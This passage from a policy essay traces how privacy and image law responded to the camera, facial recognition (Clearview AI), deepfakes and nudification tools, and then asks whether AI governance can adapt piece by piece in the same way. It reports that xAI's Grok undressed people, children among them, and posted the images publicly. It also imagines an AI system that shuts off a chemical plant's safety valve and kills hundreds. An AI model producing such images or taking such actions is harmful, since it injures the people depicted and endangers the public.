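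### Whether the exception had to be so wide

The judges were afraid of giving everyone a veto over publication. If a newspaper needed consent to print a recognizable face, an official could suppress an awkward picture and one bystander could suppress a photograph of a riot. Under a narrower rule, a judge would have to decide which pictures of ordinary people are worth printing, and few people would want a judge to make that choice for a magazine.

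But a magazine cover uses a stranger's face to attract buyers much as a flour poster does, and the stranger may be just as upset. In *Privacy and the Right to One's Image*, Barbas (2018) argues that Warren and Brandeis wanted a right to control one's public image. On that view, a picture taken in public can still harm a person by showing her out of context to an audience she did not choose.

Foreign law suggests that judges can protect some of this interest without banning street scenes. Naomi Campbell won in England over a picture taken in a public street, and English newspapers still print pictures of crowds. The French have a general right to their own image, and photographers who work in both New York and Paris think New York is much freer. Yet Jomeen, in *Street Photography in New York and Paris*, reports that Paris judges also dismissed claims against two well-known street photographers,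 in the interest of free expression. The parade argument justifies an exception for crowds and public events. It gives much weaker support to the Gills' picture, in which they were the main subject, and none to Svenson's.

### Manners, notices and habit

Because the law did little to restrict the taking of pictures, people relied on manners. Smithsonian magazine describes newspapers warning readers to "beware the Kodak" and the public calling overeager amateurs "Kodak fiends". This pressure didn't deter photographers who felt no shame. In 1889 the New York Times warned that a man rejected by a young lady might photograph her off guard "just out of spite", according to History News Network. In 1900 the Ladies' Home Journal still complained that the etiquette of "kodakers" had not kept up with the camera.

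Property owners could do more, because they can set conditions for entry and remove anyone who breaks them. At least one seaside resort posted a notice forbidding Kodaks on the beach, and the Washington Monument barred cameras for a time. In 2013 a Seattle bar banned Google Glass, a head-mounted computer with a camera, before it was on general sale, and some Berlin nightclubs put stickers over the lenses of guests' phones. Such rules apply only on the owner's property, and they help people only if the owner shares their wishes, which Marion Manola's manager did not.

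People also got used to being photographed. Barbas describes city dwellers of the period learning to manage how they looked to strangers, with help from etiquette books and advertisements, though she attributes this to urban life and consumer culture as well as photography.

### Whether the fear was a panic

In *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn argue that fears like those about the Kodak follow a regular pattern. Privacy advocates make exaggerated claims about a new device, the news media pass these on to policymakers, and then people learn what the device is good for and move on. Castro and McQuinn think that, in the meantime, the panic slows the adoption of useful products and encourages bad policy. Their evidence includes a finding that seven in ten consumers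 said privacy concerns would keep them from using Google Glass. ITIF (2016) cites the Kodak as an example, since most people now carry a camera in their pocket without a second thought.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, takes a similar view of what he calls "technopanics". He argues that they distract people from more serious risks and lead to calls for controls on information, and that societies should rely more on people's ability to adapt. *New ITIF Study on "Privacy Panics"* (2015), a post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog he writes for, welcomed the foundation's report.

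The Kodak is an awkward example for them. Some of the harms people feared from photography did occur, to Abigail Roberson and Elizabeth Peck among others. New York then banned the advertising use that had caused the most anger, and other states followed. Fear may have faded partly because lawmakers had dealt with one of the better reasons for it. The Google Glass figure is ambiguous too, since people who decline to wear a camera on their face may understand the device well and dislike it.

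The contrary reading is that people lost the ability to go unnoticed in public and stopped noticing the loss because nobody could reverse it. A decline in complaints fits this explanation as well as it fits the panic explanation. Better evidence would be how many people have pictures of themselves removed when they can do so for free. If hardly anyone did, that would support the panic explanation, but if many did, it would suggest they had only resigned themselves to the loss.

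A 2014 ruling by the EU's highest court set up a rough version of this test by letting people ask search engines to remove outdated results about them. Google has since received more than a million requests, though they come from a small share of the population and concern all kinds of pages, not just photographs. The public reaction to *Sidis* also suggests that people were not indifferent. Barbas found that readers enjoyed the New Yorker article and then overwhelmingly sympathized with the man it exposed.

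It is also unclear how long to wait before declaring a fear unfounded. By 1953 Californians had lived with the Kodak for 65 years, and the California judges could reasonably say that a photograph only showed a public moment to more people. They did not expect that a stranger could one day use a photograph to find out the name of the person in it.

### Illinois and Clearview AI

Facial recognition software measures a face in a photograph and turns the measurements into a string of numbers, often called a faceprint, which a computer can compare with millions of others. It needs a large stock of pictures with names or web pages attached. By the 2010s people had posted billions of such pictures of themselves and one another on public websites.

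Illinois had already passed a law that covered this use, prompted by the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint. Legislators worried about who would buy its fingerprint records. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company or individual to tell people in writing, and get their written release, before collecting a fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of the face, hand or eye. It also forbids selling the data. Victims can sue for $1,000 for each careless violation or $5,000 for each deliberate or reckless one, and in 2019 the state's highest court held that they do not have to prove any further injury. In 2024 the legislature limited people to one award each, after a ruling had let them count every scan separately. The act does not treat a photograph as biometric data, but judges have let people sue over faceprints made from photographs.

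In January 2020 the New York Times reported that Clearview AI, a small American company, had copied more than three billion pictures from Facebook, YouTube and other sites. Its customers, mostly police forces, could upload a picture of a stranger and receive matching pictures with links to where they had appeared. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the Illinois act that May. Clearview replied that the First Amendment protected its analysis of public pictures. This was close to the reasoning in *Gill* that nothing already public can be private. Judge Pamela Meyerson let the case go ahead in August 2021, holding that Illinois could require consent for a faceprint even when the photograph was public.

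In May 2022 Clearview settled and agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses and individuals anywhere in the country, and to keep it from Illinois police and other state and local agencies for five years. It did not have to delete its pictures, and it kept its police customers in other states. A separate group of lawsuits was brought for people across the country whose faces Clearview had copied. The company could not afford a large payment, so in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the claimants a 23 percent stake, then worth about $52 million, which means they gain if Clearview does well.

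### Camera glasses

Glasses with a camera, a microphone and an AI assistant combine all of these problems. Meta has sold them under the Ray-Ban brand since 2023. A small light shows when they are recording, but bystanders may not notice it or know what it means. In October 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair to a face search engine and showed that they could identify strangers and find their home addresses. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning to add facial recognition to the glasses.

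American law mostly treats the glasses as a bundle of older devices, so the answer depends on what the wearer does with them:

| What the wearer does | Rule that applies | Position of a stranger in the street |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a picture | Privacy torts and state statutes like New York's | Usually no claim, as in *Gill*, unless the picture is used in advertising |
| Records a conversation | Federal and state eavesdropping laws | Depends on the state. Federal law needs one participant's consent, but some states require everyone's if the talk is private |
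| Identifies a face | Biometric statutes in a few states | Can sue in Illinois. In Texas only the attorney general can |
| Sends the picture to an AI company | The wearer's contract with the company | Has signed nothing and may never find out |

A tourist wearing the glasses in Chicago can therefore photograph everyone on a train, but if the glasses start matching faces, whoever collects the faceprints needs written permission from each passenger. A passenger in New York City would have no comparable right to sue the wearer, and the tourist could hang the portraits in a gallery under the rule in *Foster*.

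## Statutes on intimate images, from hidden cameras to AI-made nudes

American law was always stricter about nude pictures than about street photographs. In 1888, the year of the first Kodak, the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock arrested an amateur photographer. According to a newspaper report quoted in Smithsonian magazine, he was selling pictures that put "the heads of innocent women on the undraped bodies of other females".

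The charge was most likely obscenity, as it usually was in Comstock's cases. Princeton University's *Frank Hegger* (2019) recounts that two years earlier he had arrested Hegger, a New York dealer, over nude photographs imported by mail from Paris. Obscenity law protected public morals, so it made no difference whose head was on the body or whether she had agreed, and the women in the composites would at most have been witnesses. Their own remedy was libel. A libel claim would have been stronger for them than for Abigail Roberson, because a picture that made a woman seem to have posed nude would certainly have damaged her reputation, but to sue she would have had to show the picture in court.

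Legislatures have since written harm-specific statutes, which forbid a particular use of a technology without restricting the technology itself. New York's 1903 act on advertising was an early example. Statutes on intimate images first covered secret photography, then the sharing of private pictures, and now also fabricated images, such as AI-made nudes.

### Under the skirt

Small video cameras, and later camera phones, let people film strangers in changing rooms and on escalators. Congress responded with the Video Voyeurism Prevention Act of 2004. It punishes anyone who deliberately photographs a person's private parts, naked or in underwear, without consent and where the person reasonably expects privacy. The act specifies that a person can have this expectation even in a public place. The maximum sentence is a year in prison. But the act applies only on federal territory, such as military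 bases and national parks, because the states deal with most ordinary crime.

Massachusetts passed a more narrowly worded law the same year, which punished secretly photographing a person "who is nude or partially nude". In August 2010 two passengers on Boston's trolleys reported Michael Robertson for pointing his phone at women's skirts. The next day the transit police seated an officer in a dress across from him, and he held the phone two or three feet away from her for about a minute. Prosecutors charged him only with attempts because they could not get far enough into his phone to see what he had captured.

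Massachusetts's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, ordered the charges dismissed in *Commonwealth vs. Michael Robertson* on 5 March 2014. Justice Botsford listed five elements of the crime, and Robertson disputed two: that the women were partially nude, and that they were somewhere they could expect privacy while undressed. The prosecutors argued that a photograph can expose a body part that clothes conceal. Botsford replied that the statute described the person, not the picture, and that a woman in a skirt is dressed "no matter what is or is not underneath". She called it "eminently reasonable" for a woman to expect that no stranger will photograph up her skirt, but held that the statute did not address it. Judge Oetken read the word "voice" much more broadly in the Lovo case. Judges have good reason to read criminal statutes more strictly, since people should be able to tell beforehand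 what may send them to prison.

Legislative leaders promised a new law the same day, according to WBUR's *'Upskirt' Photos Not Illegal, Mass. High Court Rules* (2014). The legislature passed one the next day, according to ABA Journal's *Upskirt photos not illegal under Mass. law, state high court rules*, and the governor signed it on 7 March. The law could not be used against Robertson because a new crime cannot apply to earlier conduct. A later defendant, who had secretly filmed with his cellphone, argued that legislators had meant to cover public places but that the law's wording again failed to do so. The judges upheld his conviction in *Commonwealth v. Valdeir Aguiar Do Nascimento* (FindLaw).

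### Pictures shared without consent

Laws against voyeurism do not help a woman who sends a nude picture to her boyfriend and finds it online after they separate, because she agreed to the picture. New Jersey had a law that covered her case from 2004, but most states had none before California passed one in October 2013. California's law at first applied only when the person who shared a picture had also taken it, so the legislature had to add selfies the next year. In May 2025, less than twelve years after California's law, South Carolina became the fiftieth state with such a law. By contrast, some states still did not recognize a right to privacy more than a century after Georgia did.

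Most of these laws were written for genuine pictures. A composite like those of 1888 shows one woman's face and another's body, so a defendant could argue that it revealed nothing private about either woman.

### Images that no camera took

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to fabricated ones from July 2019, and that autumn California passed a law letting the people depicted sue. Soon the software needed only one ordinary photograph, and users began targeting their classmates instead of celebrities. In October 2023 Elliston Berry, a fourteen-year-old in Texas, learned that a boy at her school had made fake nude images of her and her friends and was sharing them. Her family tried for months to get the images off Snapchat, which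 removed them after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, call it a resounding demonstration of bipartisan cooperation. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image online without the consent of the person shown, whether the image is genuine or synthetic. A fake counts if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real picture. For images of adults, prosecutors must also prove that the publication caused harm or that the publisher meant it to, and the crime does not cover matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

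The criminal part took effect immediately, but Congress gave platforms a year to prepare for their new duties. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host user posts have had to remove an intimate image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces this part and runs a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests.

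The FTC reminded Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X of the deadline a week in advance, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). Its first enforcement step was to send warning letters to twelve "nudify" websites, which digitally undress people in photographs that customers upload (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026). A removal duty is hard to apply to these sites because a site that gives a customer a fake nude has published nothing if the customer keeps it, and the victim cannot ask for the removal of a picture she has never seen.

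### Grok and the rules for tools

Around the beginning of 2026, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request and post the results publicly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's deadline for platforms was still months away. The Act would not have covered many of the images anyway, because it applies only to nudity and explicit sexual conduct, and Grok often put its subjects, including children, in swimsuits.

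Minnesota's legislators were already considering a different kind of rule, which they enacted on 7 May 2026 by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The law forbids website operators and software developers to let users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part absent from the original photograph. The penalty can reach $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Because the company has to prevent the picture from being made, a victim does not have to find it or ask for its removal.

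The European Union adopted a more elaborate ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not market an AI system meant to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A general image generator is also illegal if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters, refusals and a way to act on reports of misuse. The rule also covers audio and video, and a parallel one covers child sexual abuse material. Fines go up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

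Cartoons, medical simulations and pictures that reveal no intimate parts remain lawful under the regulation. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to outrage over Grok, yet the ban does not cover an image of a woman in an ordinary swimsuit. An app that makes nude pictures is legal if it reliably collects proof that the person shown has agreed.

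| Law | What it forbids or requires | Who must act | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Voyeurism Prevention Act (2004) | Secretly photographing private parts, on federal territory | The photographer | Before taking the picture |
| Massachusetts amendment (2014) | Secretly photographing private parts, including under clothing | The photographer | Before taking the picture |
| State laws on intimate images (mostly from 2013) | Sharing a private sexual picture without consent | The person sharing it | Before sharing |
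| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | Publishing a real or fake intimate image online without consent | The person publishing it | Before publishing |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform part | Removing the image and its copies | The platform, once someone makes a valid request | Within 48 hours |
| Minnesota's ban (on hold) | Letting users make fake nudes of identifiable people | The operator or developer | Before offering the tool |
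| EU ban | Supplying a system built for such images or lacking safeguards against them, or using one to make them | The provider and the professional user | Before supplying or using it |

A student who makes a nude picture of an adult classmate and shows it to nobody commits no crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The EU ban would not apply to him either, because the AI Act excludes private, non-professional use, although national law might apply. The ban could apply to the company that supplied the tool. His position is much like that of the amateur of 1891 who kept a stranger's snapshot in his album, except that lawmakers now regulate the company that makes the tool. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not cover the man Comstock arrested either, because it applies to online publication and he sold prints.

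### How long each response took

The lag for these laws again depends on which events are chosen.

| Starting event | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Robertson's arrest, August 2010 | Massachusetts bans upskirt photography, March 2014 | About 3 years 7 months |
| *Robertson* ruling, 5 March 2014 | The same ban | 2 days |
| First deepfakes, late 2017 | Virginia's law takes effect, July 2019 | About 19 months |
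| First deepfakes, late 2017 | TAKE IT DOWN Act signed, May 2025 | About 7½ years |
| First deepfakes, late 2017 | Platforms' removal duty begins, May 2026 | About 8½ years |
| Grok episode, January 2026 | EU ban begins to apply, December 2026 | About 11 months |
| First deepfakes, late 2017 | EU ban begins to apply, December 2026 | About 9 years |

The two-day figure is the least reliable, because bills to amend the Massachusetts statute had already been before the legislature in 2013, as Botsford mentioned in a footnote. According to IPVM's *How Upskirt Surveillance Videos Can Be Legal*, one of them made no progress until the ruling drew attention. Massachusetts also had models to copy, since Florida and New York already had laws that covered upskirt photographs. The nine months between *Roberson* and New York's act are a fairer comparison, because Parker's court had revealed a gap in the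 law that few New Yorkers had noticed.

The EU would almost certainly have taken longer than eleven months if it had needed a separate bill, but by luck a suitable one was already under way. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, before the Grok episode, mainly to delay and simplify other parts of the AI Act. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) notes that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal nine days before some of the duties it postponed were due to begin. In March, members of the European Parliament who wanted a ban could therefore attach it to a bill that governments were in a hurry to pass.

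Measuring Virginia's lag from the composites of 1888 gives 131 years, which is as misleading as Minnesota's 110-year lag for the right to privacy. Before about 2017, few people had the skill to make a convincing composite, and libel and obscenity law could deal with those who did.

### What made these laws quick

The usual explanation for why these laws passed quickly is that the victims were identifiable, nearly everyone agreed that the conduct was wrong, and the rule was narrow. Elliston Berry could tell a senator what had happened to her. Hardly anyone defends using AI to make a nude image from a schoolgirl's photograph, and the votes in Congress and Minnesota were nearly unanimous. A narrow rule also doesn't affect most businesses. General privacy law lacks these advantages. The harms it addresses are small and spread over millions of people, many companies make money from personal data,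 and Congress has never passed a comprehensive privacy statute for business.

Massachusetts is a good test of the explanation, because it took ten years to pass a law with the same three features. The legislature that banned upskirt photography in two days did not make it a crime to share an adult's intimate pictures without consent until June 2024, when every state but South Carolina had already done so. The victims were as identifiable as Robertson's and at least as badly hurt. The House approved a bill unanimously in 2022, but the House and Senate did not agree on a final text before the session ended. In Congress, Representative Jackie Speier introduced a bill against sharing such pictures in 2016, but it did not become a federal crime to share them until 2025.

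The three features seem to explain why a bill passes easily once legislators take it up, but not why they take it up when they do. In 2014 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that men could legally photograph up women's skirts on the way to work, and any delay in passing a new law looked like approval. No single event in the state created the same pressure to ban the sharing of intimate pictures, though there was a steady series of victims. A ban on sharing was also harder to write because, unlike a ban on upskirt photographs, it has to deal with journalists, evidence in court and teenagers who send one another pictures. Civil liberties groups objected to early federal drafts that did not require an intent to harm.

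It also matters whom a law burdens. People who post their former partners' pictures have no trade association, and several large platforms supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Minnesota's ban passed quickly, with 197 votes in favor, but it burdened a company with money and lawyers, and xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. The U.S. Justice Department supported the company, according to *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026).

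### Free speech and wrongful removal

Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act mostly accept its purpose but object to its removal procedure. A platform has 48 hours to decide whether a picture is intimate, whether it shows the person complaining and whether that person consented. The platform can face a large penalty for leaving the picture up, but the act protects it from liability for taking down lawful material in good faith, so its safest choice is to remove nearly everything people report. A rival could use the procedure to remove pictures an adult performer posted of herself, and an official could use it to remove a news photograph. The act sets no penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted the picture no procedure for contesting its removal. Trump added to this worry in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself.

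Supporters answer that a nude picture can reach a whole school in an afternoon, so a slower procedure would protect nobody. That is a good argument for removing pictures first, but not for denying an appeal afterwards. Even the NO FAKES Act, the pending bill on digital replicas, lets the person who posted the material dispute a notice, though on poor terms. Congress could add a similar procedure without lengthening the 48 hours. There is little evidence yet of how often platforms remove lawful pictures under the 48-hour rule, which took effect only months ago.

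The objection to Minnesota's nudification ban is more serious, because the ban covers tools and not only what people publish. Under American constitutional law, a rule that restricts speech because of its content has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. In 2020 Minnesota's supreme court held that the state's law on sharing intimate images met this test. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, quotes the features the judges relied on. The law defined the images precisely, covered only intentional sharing without consent, and had seven exemptions, including ones for journalism, science and medical treatment. He regards the nudification ban as badly overbroad by comparison. The attorney general's brief stressed the child sexual abuse material that Grok had produced, but Masnick points out that such material was already illegal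 and that the ban is not limited to images of minors.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September 2026. He found that the state had an interest in curbing these images, which xAI did not dispute, and that a company in real danger would not have waited nearly three months to sue. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). By then xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota, according to Ticong's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (2026). The change shows that the company could respond quickly, but not how many lawful pictures the altered version also refused to make.

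The EU's ban addresses some of these complaints. It has a consent exception and spares a general-purpose system with reasonable safeguards, even if a determined user gets past them. In April, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin research and advocacy group, had worried that developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, would be liable for what others did with them. The final text counts images as a foreseeable result only if a user can make them without "significant technical modification", and requires developers to correct misuse in ways that suit how they released the system. This helps, but someone still has to decide how much modification is significant.

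The EU ban will also be difficult to enforce against the sites that inspired it. On 3 December, a day after it took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, but people who run such sites can hide their names and move abroad. The Commission has turned to companies it can identify, demanding that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026).

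## The argument from the camera to AI governance, premise by premise

The laws on intimate images are the best evidence that AI law can grow as camera law did. Legislators saw a particular abuse, banned it and left most other uses of the technology alone. People who expect or recommend the same treatment for AI in general rely on an argument with five premises:

1. Technology set off the legal change. Cheap cameras and cheap printing let people do new wrongs, and lawmakers responded.
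2. AI's harms are of the same kind. There is a known victim, a known wrongdoer and a loss that money or a court order can repair.
3. The delay was bearable. People lived with the gaps in the law until judges and legislators closed them.
4. AI gives lawmakers as much time as the camera did.
5. Courts and legislatures can still respond as they did then.

Therefore the law will adapt to AI piece by piece, and governments may leave it to do so.

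This conclusion combines a prediction with a recommendation, and the prediction could come true even if the recommendation is bad. Courts and legislatures might deal with AI one abuse at a time while people suffer irreversible harms. The recommendation therefore depends much more than the prediction does on whether the harms can be repaired and the wait is tolerable.

Dickinson makes the best case for the recommendation, though he draws mainly on other technologies. He finds a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation in the reactions to the printing press, comic books and ChatGPT, and concludes that legal change in response to new technology should be "rare, modest, and general". The history of the camera only partly supports him. Georgia's judges did roughly what he recommends, but a statute dealt with Abigail Roberson's problem fastest.

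Three imagined harms test the premises. In the first, a company clones an actor's voice and uses it in an advertisement. In the second, an employer's software ranks job applicants and marks down anyone over fifty, and the people it rejects see only a form letter. In the third, an AI system that helps run a chemical plant switches off a safety valve, and the escaping gas kills hundreds of people.

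### Whether the camera caused the change

Writing from the time gives this premise some support. Warren and Brandeis cited instantaneous photographs as one reason for recognizing a new right, and Judge Gray discussed them in his dissent in *Roberson*.

But places with the same cameras responded at very different times, and Roberson and Pavesich had both sat for their portraits in studios. It is safer to claim only that people did new wrongs with photographs and that lawmakers eventually dealt with some of them. That claim is enough for the rest of the argument, but it can't be used to predict the pace of AI law from the pace of AI.

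AI law has also departed from the camera's order of events, in which a notorious case prompted legislation. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no single case like Roberson's had prompted it. Its drafters wrote rules in advance for software used in hiring, lending and policing, but legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. California's legislators also acted on a forecast, before any plaintiff had suffered the catastrophe they feared. The text of their 2025 act on advanced AI, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, refers to advances in capability "that could pose potential catastrophic risk".

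### Whether the harms are alike

The cloned voice fits the premise well. Paul Lehrman recognized his voice in a podcast, traced it to Lovo, and could sue under a contract and New York's 1903 act. Damages would make up for most of his loss if Lovo still had the money to pay them. According to MultiState, New York's legislators added digital replicas to the state's right of publicity law in 2025 and now also require most advertisements containing one to disclose it. Dickinson's claim that "Fraud is still fraud" is well founded in a case like this.

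Hiring software fits the comparison with the camera badly. A rejected applicant cannot tell whether she lost the job because of the software, the competition or her own record. Bias would show only in the results for thousands of applicants, which the employer or the software's maker holds. Even with those results, nobody could say which rejected applicants would have got the job without the bias.

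General law does cover some of these cases. Since 1971 the US Supreme Court has read federal civil rights law to forbid hiring tests that exclude one group disproportionately without a business reason, even if the employer meant no harm. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than a hundred employers that used its screening tools had rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Judge Rita Lin let much of his case go ahead in 2024, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants over forty to join his age claim. The case supports Dickinson's view that old rules can cover new software, but it depended on a man who had applied for more than a hundred jobs and inferred from the time of an email that software had rejected him.

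Citron (2024), in *A More Perfect Privacy*, describes an older dispute over hidden records that resembles the hiring case more closely than any dispute over a photograph. From 1967 the National Crime Information Center, later run by the FBI, let police forces share criminal records by computer. Governor Francis Sargent of Massachusetts told Congress about a man who had served a sentence, been pardoned, moved to another state and enrolled in college. The college expelled him when it received a record of his conviction, and refused to take him back after the governor's office explained the pardon. Employers also received arrest records, including those of people who had never been convicted. In 1971 Judge Gerhard Gesell ruled that the FBI could not send such records to private employers. A senator then added a provision to a spending bill that allowed the practice to resume, and President Nixon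 signed the bill.

Photographs also harmed people without their knowledge. Erno Nussenzweig learned of his portrait four years after the exhibition, too late to sue, and most people whose faces Clearview AI copied will never know whether anyone has searched for them. The premise therefore describes Roberson and Peck better than it describes people harmed by photographs in general.

In the chemical accident, the victims' families know what happened but may struggle to establish who is responsible. The plant's owner, the software's developer and the company that installed it can each blame the others. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which covers the most advanced models, expressly leaves developers free to argue that someone else is to blame. A clear verdict could not bring back the dead, and it might not yield much money, because a company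 cannot pay out more than it owns. The threat of a judgment larger than its assets therefore gives the company no further reason to be careful.

| Harm | Does the victim know? | Who is responsible? | Can a court repair the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice in an advertisement | Yes, once somebody recognizes the voice | The advertiser or its supplier | Mostly, with money and an injunction |
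| Biased hiring software | Rarely | The employer, the software's maker or both | In part |
| Accident that kills hundreds | The survivors do | Several companies, each with someone else to blame | No |

Lawmakers have kept liability useful for very large accidents by passing special laws in advance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Some draw on the liability laws for nuclear power, which often make the plant's operator responsible, cap total liability and require insurance or a government guarantee. An AI developer could carry insurance under a similar law, but lawmakers would have to pass it before the accident.

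### Whether the delay was bearable

Harry Kalven counted only about 300 reported privacy cases by the 1960s, which suggests that most Americans got along well enough without a privacy tort. Waiting also had benefits. Senator Ellsworth's 1897 bill would have sent editors to prison for printing a governor's portrait. The legislators who wrote New York's lasting statute six years later had a real case and a judge's suggested rule to work from. Dickinson adds that American agencies often leave outdated regulations in place because the procedures for changing them are now so elaborate.

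But a count of lawsuits is weak evidence of how much people suffered, because it leaves out everyone who could not sue. Washington's highest court rejected the right to privacy in 1911, so a person there whose face appeared in an advertisement the next year had little reason to go to court. Elizabeth Peck waited five years to win the right to a trial. Women in Massachusetts whose former partners posted their nude pictures waited until 2024 for a law that made this a crime.

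A rule that is too loose is also likely to last longer than one that is too strict. On Crootof and Ard's account of who has to push for a change in the law, companies that lose money under a strict rule can organize to relax it far more easily than people like Mobley can organize to tighten a loose one. Recent events in Europe fit this account but don't prove it. The AI Act's duties for hiring software and other stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that businesses worried about that date because standards and technical guidelines were not ready, which is a fair complaint. The EU postponed those duties by sixteen months, and the duties for systems inside products such as machinery by one year. Job applicants were in no position to negotiate a similar concession.

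Delay harms rejected job applicants more than it harmed Roberson, because their losses build on one another. If software rejects a woman at fifty-one, she may be out of work for a year, and other employers' software may then score her lower because of the gap. For the chemical accident, waiting for a test case means waiting for people to die. Governments have often made safety rules after fires and shipwrecks, and the world could learn from those disasters because each one was limited. The argument for waiting is much weaker if the first disaster could be far larger than any of them.

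### Whether AI allows as much time

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, has been falling about 13-fold a year. Roberson lost in June 1902 and New York enacted its statute in April 1903, a little over nine months later, or ten after rounding up. Ten months is 10/12 of a year, so at Epoch's rate the cost falls by this factor:

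13^(10/12) ≈ 8.5

A task that cost $100 on the day of the judgment would cost about $12 when the legislature acted. The cost would fall by a factor of about 6.8 over exactly nine months, and by a factor of about 31 over the EU's sixteen-month postponement.

Photography became cheaper much more slowly. The first Kodak cost $25 in 1888 and the Brownie cost $1 in 1900, a 25-fold drop in twelve years, or about 1.3-fold a year. At Epoch's rate, AI would become 25 times cheaper in about fifteen months. The comparison is rough, because the Brownie was a simpler camera and Epoch measured the cost of getting answers from a model, not of building one.

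However, a cheaper capability does not necessarily raise a new legal question. A voice clone that costs an eighth as much to make is the same wrong under the same section of New York's Civil Rights Law. Photographs became steadily cheaper throughout the twentieth century, and New York did not have to rewrite its rule on advertising each time the price fell. Bennett Moses points out that most conduct with a new device already falls under some existing law. Lawmakers need to keep up with new kinds of conduct, which appear far less often than new benchmark scores.

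That is a good answer for the cloned voice, but falling costs can still cause trouble in two ways. The first is the volume of cases. Courts that handled roughly five privacy cases a year could not have handled fifty thousand, so a sound rule may need different enforcement. Congress accepted this for nonconsensual intimate images when the TAKE IT DOWN Act required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, without a lawsuit.

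The other problem is that access to dangerous AI may spread. The American statutes on advanced AI apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and their heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Those limits make sense while only a few rich companies can build dangerous systems. California's legislators conceded in their act that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the leading ones, might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." They did not say how they would know when that time had come. Epoch's figure doesn't settle the question either, because a fall in the cost of using models is weak evidence of when a small company could train one.

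### Whether courts and legislatures can still respond

State legislatures have responded about as quickly as New York did in 1903. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to prevent catastrophic harms. He then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Goodwin (2025) calls the first law of its kind in the United States. The California State Assembly's analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom's veto therefore led to a narrower law within a year, much as the *Roberson* judgment had, although in this case no injured person was waiting for a remedy.

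New York and Illinois followed. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, largely modeled on the other two acts, on 6 July 2026. The EU's main law, the AI Act, took much longer. Cooley notes that it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. The high-risk duties will now apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

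| Measure | Decision | Main duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Proposed April 2021, in force August 2024, postponed July 2026 | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for systems inside products |
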